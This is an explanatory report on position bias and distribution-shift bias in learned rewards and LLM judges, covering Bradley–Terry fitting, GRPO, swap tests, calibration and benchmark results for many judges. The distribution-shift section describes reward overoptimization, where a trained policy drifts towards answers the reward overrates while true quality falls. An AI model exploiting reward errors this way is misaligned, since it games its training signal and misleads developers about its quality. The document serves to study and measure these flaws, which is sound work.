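# Position bias and distribution-shift bias in learned rewards for language model training

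## How learned rewards work and where the two biases enter

A learned reward is a score or verdict from a trained model that developers use, while training a second model, in place of a human judgement or an exact answer check. The second model, called the policy, is usually a language model, which writes text one short fragment (a token) at a time. Developers use learned rewards because most chatbot requests, such as one for a condolence letter, have no exact check like those a computer can run on a sum or a piece of code. Paying people to read every answer the policy writes during training would cost far too much. Instead, people judge a limited number of answers, a model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use these predictions to train the policy.

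A learned reward's predictions can go wrong in two ways that seem unrelated at first. Position bias is a change in the score or verdict caused by the order of the answers or options, with their content unchanged. Distribution-shift bias is systematic misscoring that appears when the questions or answers differ from those the reward was trained on.

### One prompt through the pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward.

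Suppose the prompt is "Why does my bread rise so slowly in winter?" The instruction-following model writes two answers. Answer a explains that yeast works slowly in a cold kitchen and suggests a warmer shelf. Answer b gives only the cause, in one line. A human rater picks a, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer become one record in the training data. Raters compare answers because comparing is easier than scoring. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

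Developers fit the reward to many thousands of such records, most commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength r and sets

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal strengths give 50%. If the reward model scores answer a at 1.2 and answer b at 0.4, the gap of 0.8 gives a 69% chance that a rater prefers a. The loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

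loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Here the loss is about 0.37. If the rater had picked b, it would have been about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is sigmoid(gap) − 1, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have a large effect on the weights, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

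The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Zhao proves that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. If an answer to the bread question scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, the scores therefore do not show that the bread answer is better.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an untested hypothesis about raters under stress, but its statistical argument applies to any labeller. Independent errors around a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, while errors that consistently push in the same direction remain in the learned reward. A labeller's bias towards whichever answer comes first could be either kind of error. If developers shuffle the order, this bias mostly adds noise to the labels and shrinks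 the learned reward gaps between answers. If one model's answers always come first, the learned reward will favour that model's style.

### Three kinds of learned reward

A scalar reward model takes one prompt and one answer and returns a number. Developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model, which turns the internal state at the last token into the score. The model scores each candidate answer separately, so the order of the candidates cannot affect the result. The order of options within the prompt still can, for instance when the question lists options A to D.

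A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, then states which answer is better. Many developers call it a generative reward model when they use it as the reward in training. The judge may give its verdict as text, often after some written reasoning, or the verdict may be read from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "A" and "B", which yield a graded preference. One answer has to come first in the input. Lambert reprints the judging prompt of MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, which tells the judge to avoid position biases and not to let the order of the answers influence its decision, but nothing in how a language model is built guarantees that it will comply. Replacing human raters with AI ones makes labels much cheaper, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), lists position bias among the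 drawbacks, along with a judge's preference for its own output.

Some judges read a whole list of answers and return a ranking or a score for each answer. Two answers have two possible orders and five have 120, so a list judge can give inconsistent results across far more orderings. Developers can also fit a scalar reward r to rankings from people or judges with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The top answer is chosen from the full list with probability proportional to exp(r), the second is chosen from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. With two answers, this is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

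### From scores to training

The simplest way to use a learned reward is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If all n answers are equally good, the developer keeps the one whose reward is most overestimated.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights, making well-rewarded answers more likely next time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the reward model scores them all. Each answer then receives an advantage, which measures how far it beat its siblings:

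advantage = reward − group mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

A positive advantage raises the probability of that answer's tokens, and a negative one lowers it. A clipping rule flattens the objective once the probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, which limits the step taken on any one batch. The current policy then writes new answers, which are called on-policy because they come from that policy, and the cycle repeats. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the group mean as the baseline. Subtracting the mean also removes any constant that the reward adds to every answer to a prompt, which suits a Bradley–Terry reward because its zero point is arbitrary.

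Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. If four answers have rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four near-identical answers with rewards 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 get exactly the same advantages. Lambert describes this effect as a bias towards questions whose answers score nearly alike, and reports a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. However, the variant gives less weight to hard questions on which only one or two attempts succeed, and those may carry the most useful signal. When the reward is learned, a gap of 0.01 between two answers may be only reward-model error, yet the division can give it the same effect on the advantages as a gap of 1.

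### What a reward error does to the policy

Developers seldom let the policy chase reward freely. They add a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the starting model. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind it, is the average over the policy's answers of log(p(y) / p₀(y)), where p(y) is the policy's probability of answer y and p₀(y) is the starting model's. With a penalty of strength λ, training aims to maximise

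average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model).

For a fixed prompt this problem has an exact solution:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the starting model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that p is the unique optimum. It solves the formula for the reward, r(y) = λ log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + λ log Z, and substitutes that into the objective for an arbitrary policy q. The terms in p₀ cancel, leaving λ log Z − λ × KL(q, p). The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q is p and positive otherwise. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical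 physics and to control theory, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

Now compare two answers. Dividing p(a) by p(b) removes Z:

p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ).

If the reward model overrates a by Δr and scores b correctly, the trained policy's odds of producing a rather than b are exp(Δr/λ) times what they should be. With Δr = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. In the Bradley–Terry model, the same error only moves the predicted preference between two equally good answers from 50% to 62%. But if the starting model wrote a once for every 100 times it wrote an equally good b, the trained policy writes a about three times for every two times it writes b. Raising λ to 1 cuts the factor to 1.65, but it also weakens the policy's response to correct reward differences. No choice of λ removes only the errors,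 because λ scales errors and correct differences alike.

In the same formula, an error that adds equally to the reward of every answer to a prompt is harmless, because dividing by Z cancels it. Position bias and distribution shift matter because both can produce errors that differ between answers to the same prompt.

The figure of 148 may not hold in practice. Zhao treats the solution as an idealised calculation over a finite set of answers, whereas real training takes noisy steps towards the optimum and may stop well short of it. An answer that the starting model would essentially never write also remains unlikely at any plausible reward. The exponential form still explains why a good average score on old data is weak reassurance. In a theoretical analysis, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) argue that small prediction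 error on the starting model's answers does not by itself guarantee a good trained policy, because the reweighting can magnify mild errors wherever the reward is high.

### Position bias as broken symmetry

The order of two answers carries no information about which is better (unless someone arranged them by quality), so a sound judge should ignore it. Write J(a, b) for the probability that a judge gives to the answer listed first, when a comes first and b second. Ignoring the order means

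J(a, b) = 1 − J(b, a).

If the judge gives response a an 80% chance of being better than b when a comes first, it should also give a an 80% chance when b comes first. Position bias is a systematic difference between these two probabilities. Similarly, shuffling a list should not change the ranking of its entries, and relabelling or moving the options in a multiple-choice question should not change the scores of the answers.

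A toy model shows when position bias changes a verdict. Suppose the judge adds a bonus δ to whichever answer comes first, so that J(a, b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b) + δ). For the bread answers, whose gap is 0.8, a bonus of 1 means the judge prefers a with probability 86% when a comes first, but prefers b with probability 55% when b comes first. The verdict flips in this way for any pair whose gap is smaller than δ, while pairs with a larger gap keep the same winner with distorted confidence. Real judges may not follow this rule exactly, but it shows why close pairs are the most likely to flip. Close pairs become common when a policy is already fairly good at a prompt and writes several answers to it.

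In the swap test, a tester checks for such flips by asking the judge about the same two answers in both orders and comparing the verdicts. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer both times. The test requires no human labels, because if the judge prefers different answers in the two orders, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever answer is better. It requires one extra call to the judge per pair.

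A judge can have perfect position consistency and still judge badly, for example by always picking the longer answer or always picking the worse one. An inconsistent judge doesn't necessarily favor one position, since a judge that samples its verdicts at random will also contradict itself. Distinguishing position bias from randomness requires finer measures than a consistency rate.

### Distribution shift and why it needs new labels

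A reward model is trained on one set of prompts and answers, but the ones it scores later can be different. In prompt shift, the prompts change, as when a reward model trained on casual chat later scores answers to questions about contract law. In response shift, the prompts stay the same but the answers change, for instance because a newer model writes longer replies in a different format. A reward model's input is the prompt and answer together, so statisticians would call both of these covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule that links them to correct outputs does not. Concept shift is a change in the rule itself, such as when raters adopt a new standard for helpfulness, and it makes the model's scores out of date even for familiar answers.

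Distribution-shift bias occurs when a learned reward has not learned something general enough to score new material well, and its errors lean in some direction. For example, it may score confident prose too highly because the confident answers in its training data happened to be the correct ones. A shift does not always produce a bias, since some rewards may generalize well enough to score the new material accurately.

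Training the policy also causes a response shift. Raters compared answers from an earlier model, and each update moves the policy away from that model. Pan and colleagues point out that the reward model must then extrapolate, because the policy writes text further and further from anything in the reward model's finite dataset. In a random batch of unfamiliar answers, the reward would overrate some and underrate others, and the errors might roughly cancel. But training moves the policy towards high scores, and therefore towards the overrated answers. If this continues far enough, it leads to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The KL penalty slows the drift, while fresh preference data from the current policy addresses the underlying mismatch. For this reason, Lambert names the need for on-policy comparisons as one of the two main challenges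 in collecting preferences, along with the cost and complexity of the work.

Swapping the order of two answers exposes position bias if the verdict changes, but there is no equivalent test for distribution-shift bias. A reward model gives an unfamiliar legal answer a single score, and there is no second score that it must match. A tester can detect that the inputs are unusual, or that several reward models score them differently, but finding out which score is right usually takes new judgements on prompts and answers from the new distribution. The exceptions are tasks with an exact check, such as arithmetic, and experiments in which researchers treat the scores of a stronger model (a gold reward) as true quality.

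### Accuracy and calibration

Once labels exist, one property worth measuring is accuracy, the share of answer pairs kept out of training that the reward ranks the same way as the label. Accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, so a correct verdict at 51% confidence counts as much as one at 99%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Among all the verdicts to which a reward gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. For a scalar reward model the confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer it ranks higher, and for a judge it can come from the option probabilities or from a stated figure. The usual summary is expected calibration error. The tester sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences with weights for bin size:

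ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 90% and it is right 48 times, or 80%. On the other 40, its average confidence is 60% and it is right 24 times, or 60%. Its overall accuracy is 72%, and its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

Calibration error changes with the choice of bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin can cancel out. A judge that flips a coin and always reports 50% confidence has zero calibration error but is useless for training, so calibration means little without accuracy. Both are measured only on the distribution that supplied the labels. A reward that is accurate and well calibrated on its old prompts and answers may become confidently wrong on new ones, and testing only on the old held-out pairs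 will not reveal the change.

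## Language-model judges whose verdict depends on answer order

Researchers began applying the swap test almost as soon as they began using language models as judges. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (May 2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model. By choosing the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of the 80 questions. A month later, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found strong position bias in every judge they tested, mostly towards the first answer. Judges differ in which position they favour, though. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 tends to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

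### Three measures of an order-sensitive judge

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on two benchmarks, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, each judge compared 30 models' answers to 80 questions with those of a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B, and had to pick a winner, which gave 4,800 verdicts per judge. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, each judge compared ten models' answers to 112 questions with human solutions and could declare a tie, which gave another 2,240 verdicts. The abstract reports over 150,000 judgements, including repeated runs and some lists of three answers.

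The study uses three measures.

Repetition stability shows how far a judge agrees with itself when nothing changes. The tester asks the identical question several times in the identical order and notes what share of the runs gave the most common verdict. Averaged over N queries,

RS = (1/N) × sum over queries of (runs with the most common verdict / all runs of that query).

Position consistency keeps its earlier definition:

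PC = consistent pairs / all pairs.

Preference fairness shows which position gains from the inconsistent pairs. If the judge picks the first-listed answer both times, the pair counts towards primacy. If it picks the second-listed answer both times, the pair counts towards recency. (A tie in one order and a winner in the other counts towards the winner's position.) The raw score is

PF raw = recency count × recency share − primacy count × primacy share,

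where the two shares are fractions of the inconsistent pairs. Shi and colleagues then rescale the score to run from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to +1, for one that always picks the second. A score of 0 means that the two directions balance.

In this invented example, a judge compares answers x and y to each of five questions, three times in each order. "1" means the judge picked the answer listed first, and "2" the answer listed second.

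| Question | x listed first | y listed first | Winners on the first runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | x, x | consistent |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | y, y | consistent |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | y, x | recency |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | y, x | recency |
| 5 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | x, y | primacy |

There are ten queries, one for each question and order. All three runs agree on seven of them and only two runs agree on the other three, so repetition stability is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.90. If the first run in each order counts as the verdict, the judge is consistent on two of the five questions, so position consistency is 0.40. The raw fairness score is 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1. This score can range from −5 to 5 with five pairs, so dividing it by 5 gives a preference fairness of 0.20, a mild lean towards the second answer.

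If R pairs count towards recency and P towards primacy, the raw preference fairness score is (R² − P²) / (R + P), which simplifies to R − P. Preference fairness is therefore the net share of all pairs that flip towards the second position. It is the difference between the two normalised counts that earlier studies already reported, although Shi and colleagues present it as a combination of two older measures. A judge with 30 flips in each direction out of 100 pairs scores a perfect 0, so the fairness score means little without the consistency score.

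### Results by judge and task

The table gives the scores that Shi and colleagues report for seven of the 15 judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
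| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Gemini-1.0-pro | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Even the best judges on MT-Bench gave inconsistent verdicts on 18% of pairs when the answer order was swapped. Claude-3-Haiku did so on 77% of DevBench pairs, and its fairness score of 0.75 means that nearly all of those flips favoured the second answer. Gemini-1.5-flash's consistency score of 0.92 on DevBench, the highest of any judge, is worthless because 96% of its judgements there failed, for reasons such as a badly formatted reply.

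A judge's position bias on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude-3.5-Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench, but on DevBench its verdict changed with answer order on 24% of pairs, and in nearly all of those it favored the second answer. GPT-4 showed no clear preference on MT-Bench but favored the first answer on DevBench. Within MT-Bench, GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding questions and less consistent on the others. A developer who measures a judge's bias on chat and applies a fixed correction for it when the judge grades code could make the bias worse.

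Shi and colleagues argue that these flips reflect bias rather than randomness in how a judge samples its verdicts, because capable judges generally have repetition stability above 0.85 and the best exceed 0.95. The 0.85 threshold is less demanding than it sounds, since a judge that chooses between two options by flipping a fair coin scores 0.75 on average over three runs.

A judge's stability across repeated runs (RS) can be used to estimate how much inconsistency comes from noise. If a judge has no position bias and picks x with probability q in either order, its expected stability over three runs is 1 − q(1 − q), and its verdicts in the two orders conflict with probability 2q(1 − q). Noise alone should therefore produce an inconsistency rate of about 2 × (1 − RS). For GPT-4 on MT-Bench, with a stability of 0.97, the predicted rate is 6% of pairs, but the observed rate is 18%. GPT-4o's stability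 rounds to 1.00, which leaves almost no room for noise, yet it flipped on 24% of pairs. o1-mini, with a stability of 0.90, should flip on about 20% of pairs by chance, and it flipped on 24%. The estimate is rough because the stability scores come from a sample of the questions, but it supports the claim of real bias much better for the GPT-4 models than for o1-mini.

### Close pairs flip most

In the toy model of a judge that adds a fixed bonus to the first answer, swapping the order changes the winner only when the quality gap is small. Shi and colleagues looked for this pattern in real verdicts. For each candidate model, they computed a win rate against the fixed opponent, counting a win in both orders as 1 and a tie or an inconsistent pair as one half. They defined the quality gap as the distance between this win rate and 50%. Suppose a model wins 50 comparisons in both orders, loses 20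 in both orders and gets inconsistent verdicts on 10. Its win rate is (50 + 5) / 80, or 69%, and its quality gap is 0.19.

Consistency was lowest when the win rate was near 50% and rose as the win rate moved towards either extreme. This pattern held for each judge and on both benchmarks. Fairness also improved as the win rate moved away from 50%, though less strongly, and GPT models stayed close to balanced throughout.

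Part of this curve follows from the definitions. Without ties, if a model wins a share w of its comparisons in both orders and loses a share l in both orders, the gap is |w − l| / 2 and the consistency is w + l. Consistency is therefore at least twice the gap, so a gap of 0.4 guarantees a consistency of at least 0.8 for any judge. The drop in consistency when the models were evenly matched is more informative, because the definitions do not require it. A model with a gap of zero could win half its comparisons in both orders and lose the other half in both orders, for a consistency of 1. A better test would take the quality gap from human labels or exact checks, because here it comes from the same judges being tested.

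On more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons, at most three of the 15 judges departed from the most common verdict, and on fewer than 2%, eight or more did. On the hardest comparisons, the judges often disagreed, the models being compared were closely matched, and most of the judges showed position bias. In a stepwise regression, the average length of the answers helped only slightly to predict the direction of the bias and did not help to predict consistency.

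### Separating quality from position

By 2026 most of those judges were out of date. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, examined three newer ones with a statistical model that estimates answer quality and position bias together. For a pair x and y, let θ be half the log-odds that an unbiased judge would prefer x, and let β be the judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first. Ties have their own parameter, which cancels when x is compared with y. The log-odds that the judge prefers x to y are then

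2θ + 2β when x comes first, and 2θ − 2β when y comes first.

Adding the two expressions and dividing by 4 gives θ, while subtracting them and dividing by 4 gives β. Suppose the log-odds for x are 1.4 when x comes first (odds of about 4 to 1 for x) and −0.6 when it comes second (about 1.8 to 1 for y). Then θ is 0.2 and β is 0.5, so x is slightly better and the judge clearly favours the first position. With only one order, a tester sees only 2(θ + β) and cannot separate the answer's quality from the effect of its position. The judges in this study returned a single letter rather than probabilities, so the method needs many swapped pairs to estimate β.

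Zhang and colleagues applied it to 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. The judge could choose either summary or a tie. The table below counts the pairs on which the verdict depended on the order. The last column is calculated from these counts, assuming they are out of all 1,000 pairs.

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First position favoured | Second position favoured | Second position, share of clear cases | Second position, share of 1,000 pairs |
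|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 91.0% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 64.2% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 99.9% | 79.4% |

The clear cases are pairs where the judge chose the same position in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose the second position in 91% of these cases, but it gave the same verdict in both orders on about two thirds of all pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's figure of 64% suggests moderate bias, but it describes only 106 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the extreme case, choosing the second position in both orders on roughly four in five of all pairs.

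The estimates of β were −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For two equally good summaries, these estimates imply odds of about 3 to 1, 1.25 to 1 and 110 to 1 in favour of the second position. The direction of the estimates is more reliable than their size, because the method can understate a strong bias. In a synthetic test with a true β of 2.0, the estimate settled at 1.40.

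### The range across current judges

In a much broader survey, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found milder position bias. They ran 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. They showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the rate at which the first position won. Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004) showed almost no bias. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, DeepSeek V3.2 0.094, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, 0.192.

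Ignoring ties, this number is half the absolute value of preference fairness, so Qwen's 0.192 means that a net 38% of pairs flipped in one direction. As with preference fairness, flips in opposite directions cancel. The measure also drops the sign, so it doesn't show which position the judge favored.

Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier and reasoning models are less biased than small, cheap ones. They do tend to be, but there are exceptions. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 0.013, far below the larger GPT-5.4. Norman and colleagues had also predicted that three models built to reason at length before answering would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. Because they had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, this result is weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces position bias.

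They measured flip rates, which count reversals in both directions, for 16 of the judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with one objectively correct answer. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench questions. GPT-4o-mini went from 13% to 38% and Llama 3.3 70B from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Every flip on JudgeBench includes at least one wrong verdict, so a judge that flips on 38% of pairs can average at most 81% accuracy across both orders, even if it gets every other pair right.

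Two of the most repeatable judges were among the most position-biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988, so both gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again. A developer who checks only whether verdicts replicate will miss this bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Benchmarks can also hide the bias. RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, stores the correct answer first in every pair, so such a judge would score 100% if a tester kept that order. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to avoid this.

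### Why the studies disagree

Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lower bias scores in the larger survey, 0.041, or a net 8% of pairs, but its net figure on SummEval is about 79%. The results for GPT-4o-mini also conflict in direction. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, whereas on SummEval it leaned heavily towards the second. The first result is fragile because it rests on only 29 questions (p = 0.024), and GPT-4.1-mini, the other judge in that study, showed no significant overall lean.

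Some of the gap probably arises because summaries of the same article are often close in quality, and verdicts flip most on close pairs. The instructions may also matter, because Zhang and colleagues told the judge to output only a single letter, so it could not write out a comparison first. Neither study isolates these causes.

The test protocol alone can substantially change how often a judge appears to contradict itself. Llama 3.3 70B contradicted itself on 20% of MT-Bench pairs in the tests by Shi and colleagues and on under 8% in those by Norman and colleagues. The earlier tests sampled verdicts at a temperature of 1, which allows randomness, and did not permit ties. The later ones used a temperature of 0 and different pairs. Some of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 figures may therefore reflect how the tests were run and which pairs they used, rather than progress. To learn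 how a judge will behave as a reward, a developer has to run the swap test on the prompts, answers and instructions that the training will use.

### A proposed mechanism and a fix at inference

The bias likely comes from how a language model processes its input. A mechanism called attention builds the representation of each token from other tokens, weighted by their content and position. Most language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. When a judge compares two answers, the tokens of the second can therefore draw on the first, but not the reverse, so even identical answers would end up with different internal representations.

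Position embeddings, which encode where each token is in the text, add another asymmetry. In the common rotary form, attention depends on the distance between tokens and tends to weaken as that distance grows. The judge's verdict comes after both answers, so the second answer is closer to it.

Ziqi Wang, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, attribute position bias to causal attention, which they found generally favours distant text, and position embeddings, which favour nearby text. In a pairwise judge, the two effects would pull in opposite directions, and a different balance between them could explain why some judges lean towards the first answer and others towards the second. This explanation is an inference, and nobody has tested it on the 2026 judges discussed here.

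To remove position bias, PINE (position-invariant inference) changes the model's computation at inference time, without retraining. First, it lets the tokens of each answer attend to those of the other, while attention within an answer stays causal. Then it replaces the answers' positions from the prompt. For each part of the text, the model computes attention to each answer without position embeddings, and PINE places the answers that receive more attention nearer to that part. Because the positions now depend only on content, swapping the answers in the prompt changes neither the computation nor the verdict.

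In the 2024 tests, PINE raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs by 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases. With PINE, the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored higher than GPT-4-0125-preview, then one of the strongest commercial judges. Both models are now old, and a current judge with little position bias would gain less. PINE guarantees that answer order doesn't affect the verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right.

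PINE requires access to the model's internals, so Shi and colleagues call such methods impractical for closed models. A developer who uses a judge through a provider's interface can still query both orders and combine the verdicts, at twice the cost. If the judge returns probabilities, averaging the log-odds cancels a bias of the form 2β exactly. If it returns only a winner, developers usually count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This works tolerably for a judge that flips on 9% of pairs, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval it would turn about four fifths of the comparisons into ties and leave little training signal. Developers who own the judge's weights can also retrain it for consistency.

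### Order effects in human labels

Human raters could also favour an answer because of its position, but the human labels in SummEval cannot show whether they do. Raters scored each summary individually, from 1 to 5, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Zhang and colleagues later turned the average scores into pairwise preferences. These preferences favour summary B slightly more often than summary A (44.9% to 40.4%), but A and B reflect how the summarisation systems were numbered, not the order in which raters read the summaries. Measuring position bias in people would require an experiment that assigns the order at random and shows the same pairs in opposite orders to comparable groups of raters. The groups should be separate because a rater who sees a pair twice may remember the first verdict.

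## Reward models that favour an option by its place in the question

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so only the order of the options in the prompt can bias it, such as the order of four phones a user is choosing between or four choices in an exam question. If an answer scores higher because it names the first option listed, the reward model has a position bias that swapping the candidate answers would not reveal.

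In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found this bias in all five reward models they tested. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training pipeline but are built on different language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 8 billion and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. The Llama version, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the public ranking on RewardBench 2, a test of reward-model accuracy, when the study appeared. The fourth model, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The fifth is an older and much weaker model that OpenAssistant built on DeBERTa in 2023.

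### Lettered options and running text

The questions came from four datasets. GSM8K-MC turns grade-school maths problems into multiple-choice questions, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and BigBench supplied 18 varied tasks. PlausibleQA is a set of factual questions, and the researchers paired each correct answer with the three most plausible wrong ones.

In the lettered format, the prompt contains a question and four options marked A to D. Each candidate answer names a letter and repeats the option, for example "The answer is B. Mercury." The reward model is correct if it scores the right option highest. Fein and colleagues placed the right option at A, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy at each position. A model without position bias would be equally accurate at all four.

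In the running-text format, the options are not labelled with letters. For example, a question about which metal is liquid at room temperature is followed by "The answer is either copper, mercury, zinc, or tin." The candidate answer is only the text of an option. For this format, the researchers compared accuracy when the right option came first with accuracy when it came last.

Suppose a reward model scores the right option 0.5 above each wrong one, then adds 0.8 to whichever option is listed first. If the right option is first, it wins by 1.3. If it is anywhere else, the wrong option listed first beats it by 0.3. With four options, the model's accuracy is 100% when the right option is first and zero when it is in any of the other three places.

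Accuracy is a sensible measure because it ignores any harmless shift that reordering the options adds equally to every answer's score, but it also misses position bonuses too small to change which answer wins. If the right option leads by 3 points, a bonus of 0.8 for the first-listed option never changes the winner, yet reinforcement learning still gives the policy 0.8 extra reward for naming that option. Fein and colleagues report accuracies but not the size of the bonus, so their figures may understate the effect on training.

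### The size and direction of the bias

The table shows results for maths and MMLU. The lettered columns give the standard deviation of accuracy across the four places, in percentage points. The running-text columns give the gap in accuracy between first and last place. The two measures are on different scales.

| Reward model | Lettered, GSM8K-MC | Lettered, MMLU | Running text, GSM8K | Running text, MMLU | Favoured end of the list |
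|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 | last |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 | first |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 | first |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 | first |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 | first |

These effects are larger than their standard deviations suggest. If four accuracies have a standard deviation of 27.7 points, the best and worst places must differ by at least 48 points. For the newer models on maths, the same calculation gives a minimum difference of 13 to 30 points.

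The bias varies greatly with the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model, had a gap of 24.3 points on maths in running text, 1.8 on MMLU and none on BigBench. One plausible reason is that the candidate answers show no working, so the reward model has to judge a bare number. If it can barely tell a right number from a wrong one, even a small bonus for position will decide the winner. Judges likewise flip most often on close pairs. PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are deliberately tempting, partly fits this explanation. The newer models had lettered spreads of 5.9 to 14.3 points on it, far above their spreads on MMLU, but their running-text gaps were all below 10 points. Fein and colleagues did not test whether the bias grows as the reward gaps shrink.

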